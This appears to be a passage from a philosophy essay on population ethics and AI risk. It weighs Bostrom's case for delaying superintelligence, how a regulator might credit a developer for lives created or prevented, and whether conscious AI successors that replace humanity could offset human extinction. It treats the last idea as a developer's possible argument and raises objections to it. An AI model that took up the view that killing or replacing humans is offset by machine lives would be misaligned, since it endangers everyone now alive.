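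Existing people have less reason to wait, because on Bostrom's assumptions each has about a 22 percent chance of dying during those ten years. So counting possible people greatly increases how long it is worth waiting, even if it also increases the value of eventually succeeding. Delay has its own dangers, such as a war or a temporary pause that becomes permanent, and these would have to count against it. But a developer who launches a dangerous system early can't use the credit for future lives to cancel the charge if a later launch would have earned nearly the same credit at a lower risk.

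On some of the views about Cal, a regulator could credit Ann for creating people without charging her for preventing Cal's existence. Suppose Ann's project prevents Cal from existing but leads to the birth of two other people, each with a life at 60. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think that existing can be better for a person than never existing, but that never existing is not worse for anyone. On their view, a regulator who recorded only gains and losses to people who actually exist would credit Ann with the two new people's combined gain of 120 and charge her nothing for Cal. To treat Cal and the two new people alike, the regulator would have to compare the benefits in both outcomes, 120 if Ann goes ahead and 60 if she doesn't. The project would then have a net credit of 60, before subtracting Ben's loss of 5.

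Longer lives could reduce the number of births. If the world's population stayed at nine billion and people lived for 73 years, about 123 million would be born each year. If they lived for 1,400 years, only about 6 million would be. A successful superintelligence could therefore prevent most of the births that would otherwise have happened, without killing anyone. A policy that charged the developer for every missing person and gave no credit for longer lives would charge it for curing ageing. On the total view, the longer lives and the missing births cancel out as long as every year of life is equally good, as in Parfit's case of people who live for a thousand years.

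The symmetry may extend to the AI systems that replace us. Torres points out that Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and that Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill include non-biological descendants with at least our moral status. By such definitions, a superintelligence that killed every member of our species might not cause human extinction. Whichever definition we use, someone who values future lives impersonally has no obvious reason to ignore the lives of conscious machines. If those lives were good and numerous enough, they could more than make up for the human lives that never began.

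A developer could use this argument to reduce or even reverse the charge for possible people, but would need evidence that the machines were conscious and had good lives, which may be very hard to get. People who value humanity in particular would still count its replacement as a loss. And if benefits to new beings can't offset harm to existing people, the developer would still owe the full cost of more than eight billion deaths.
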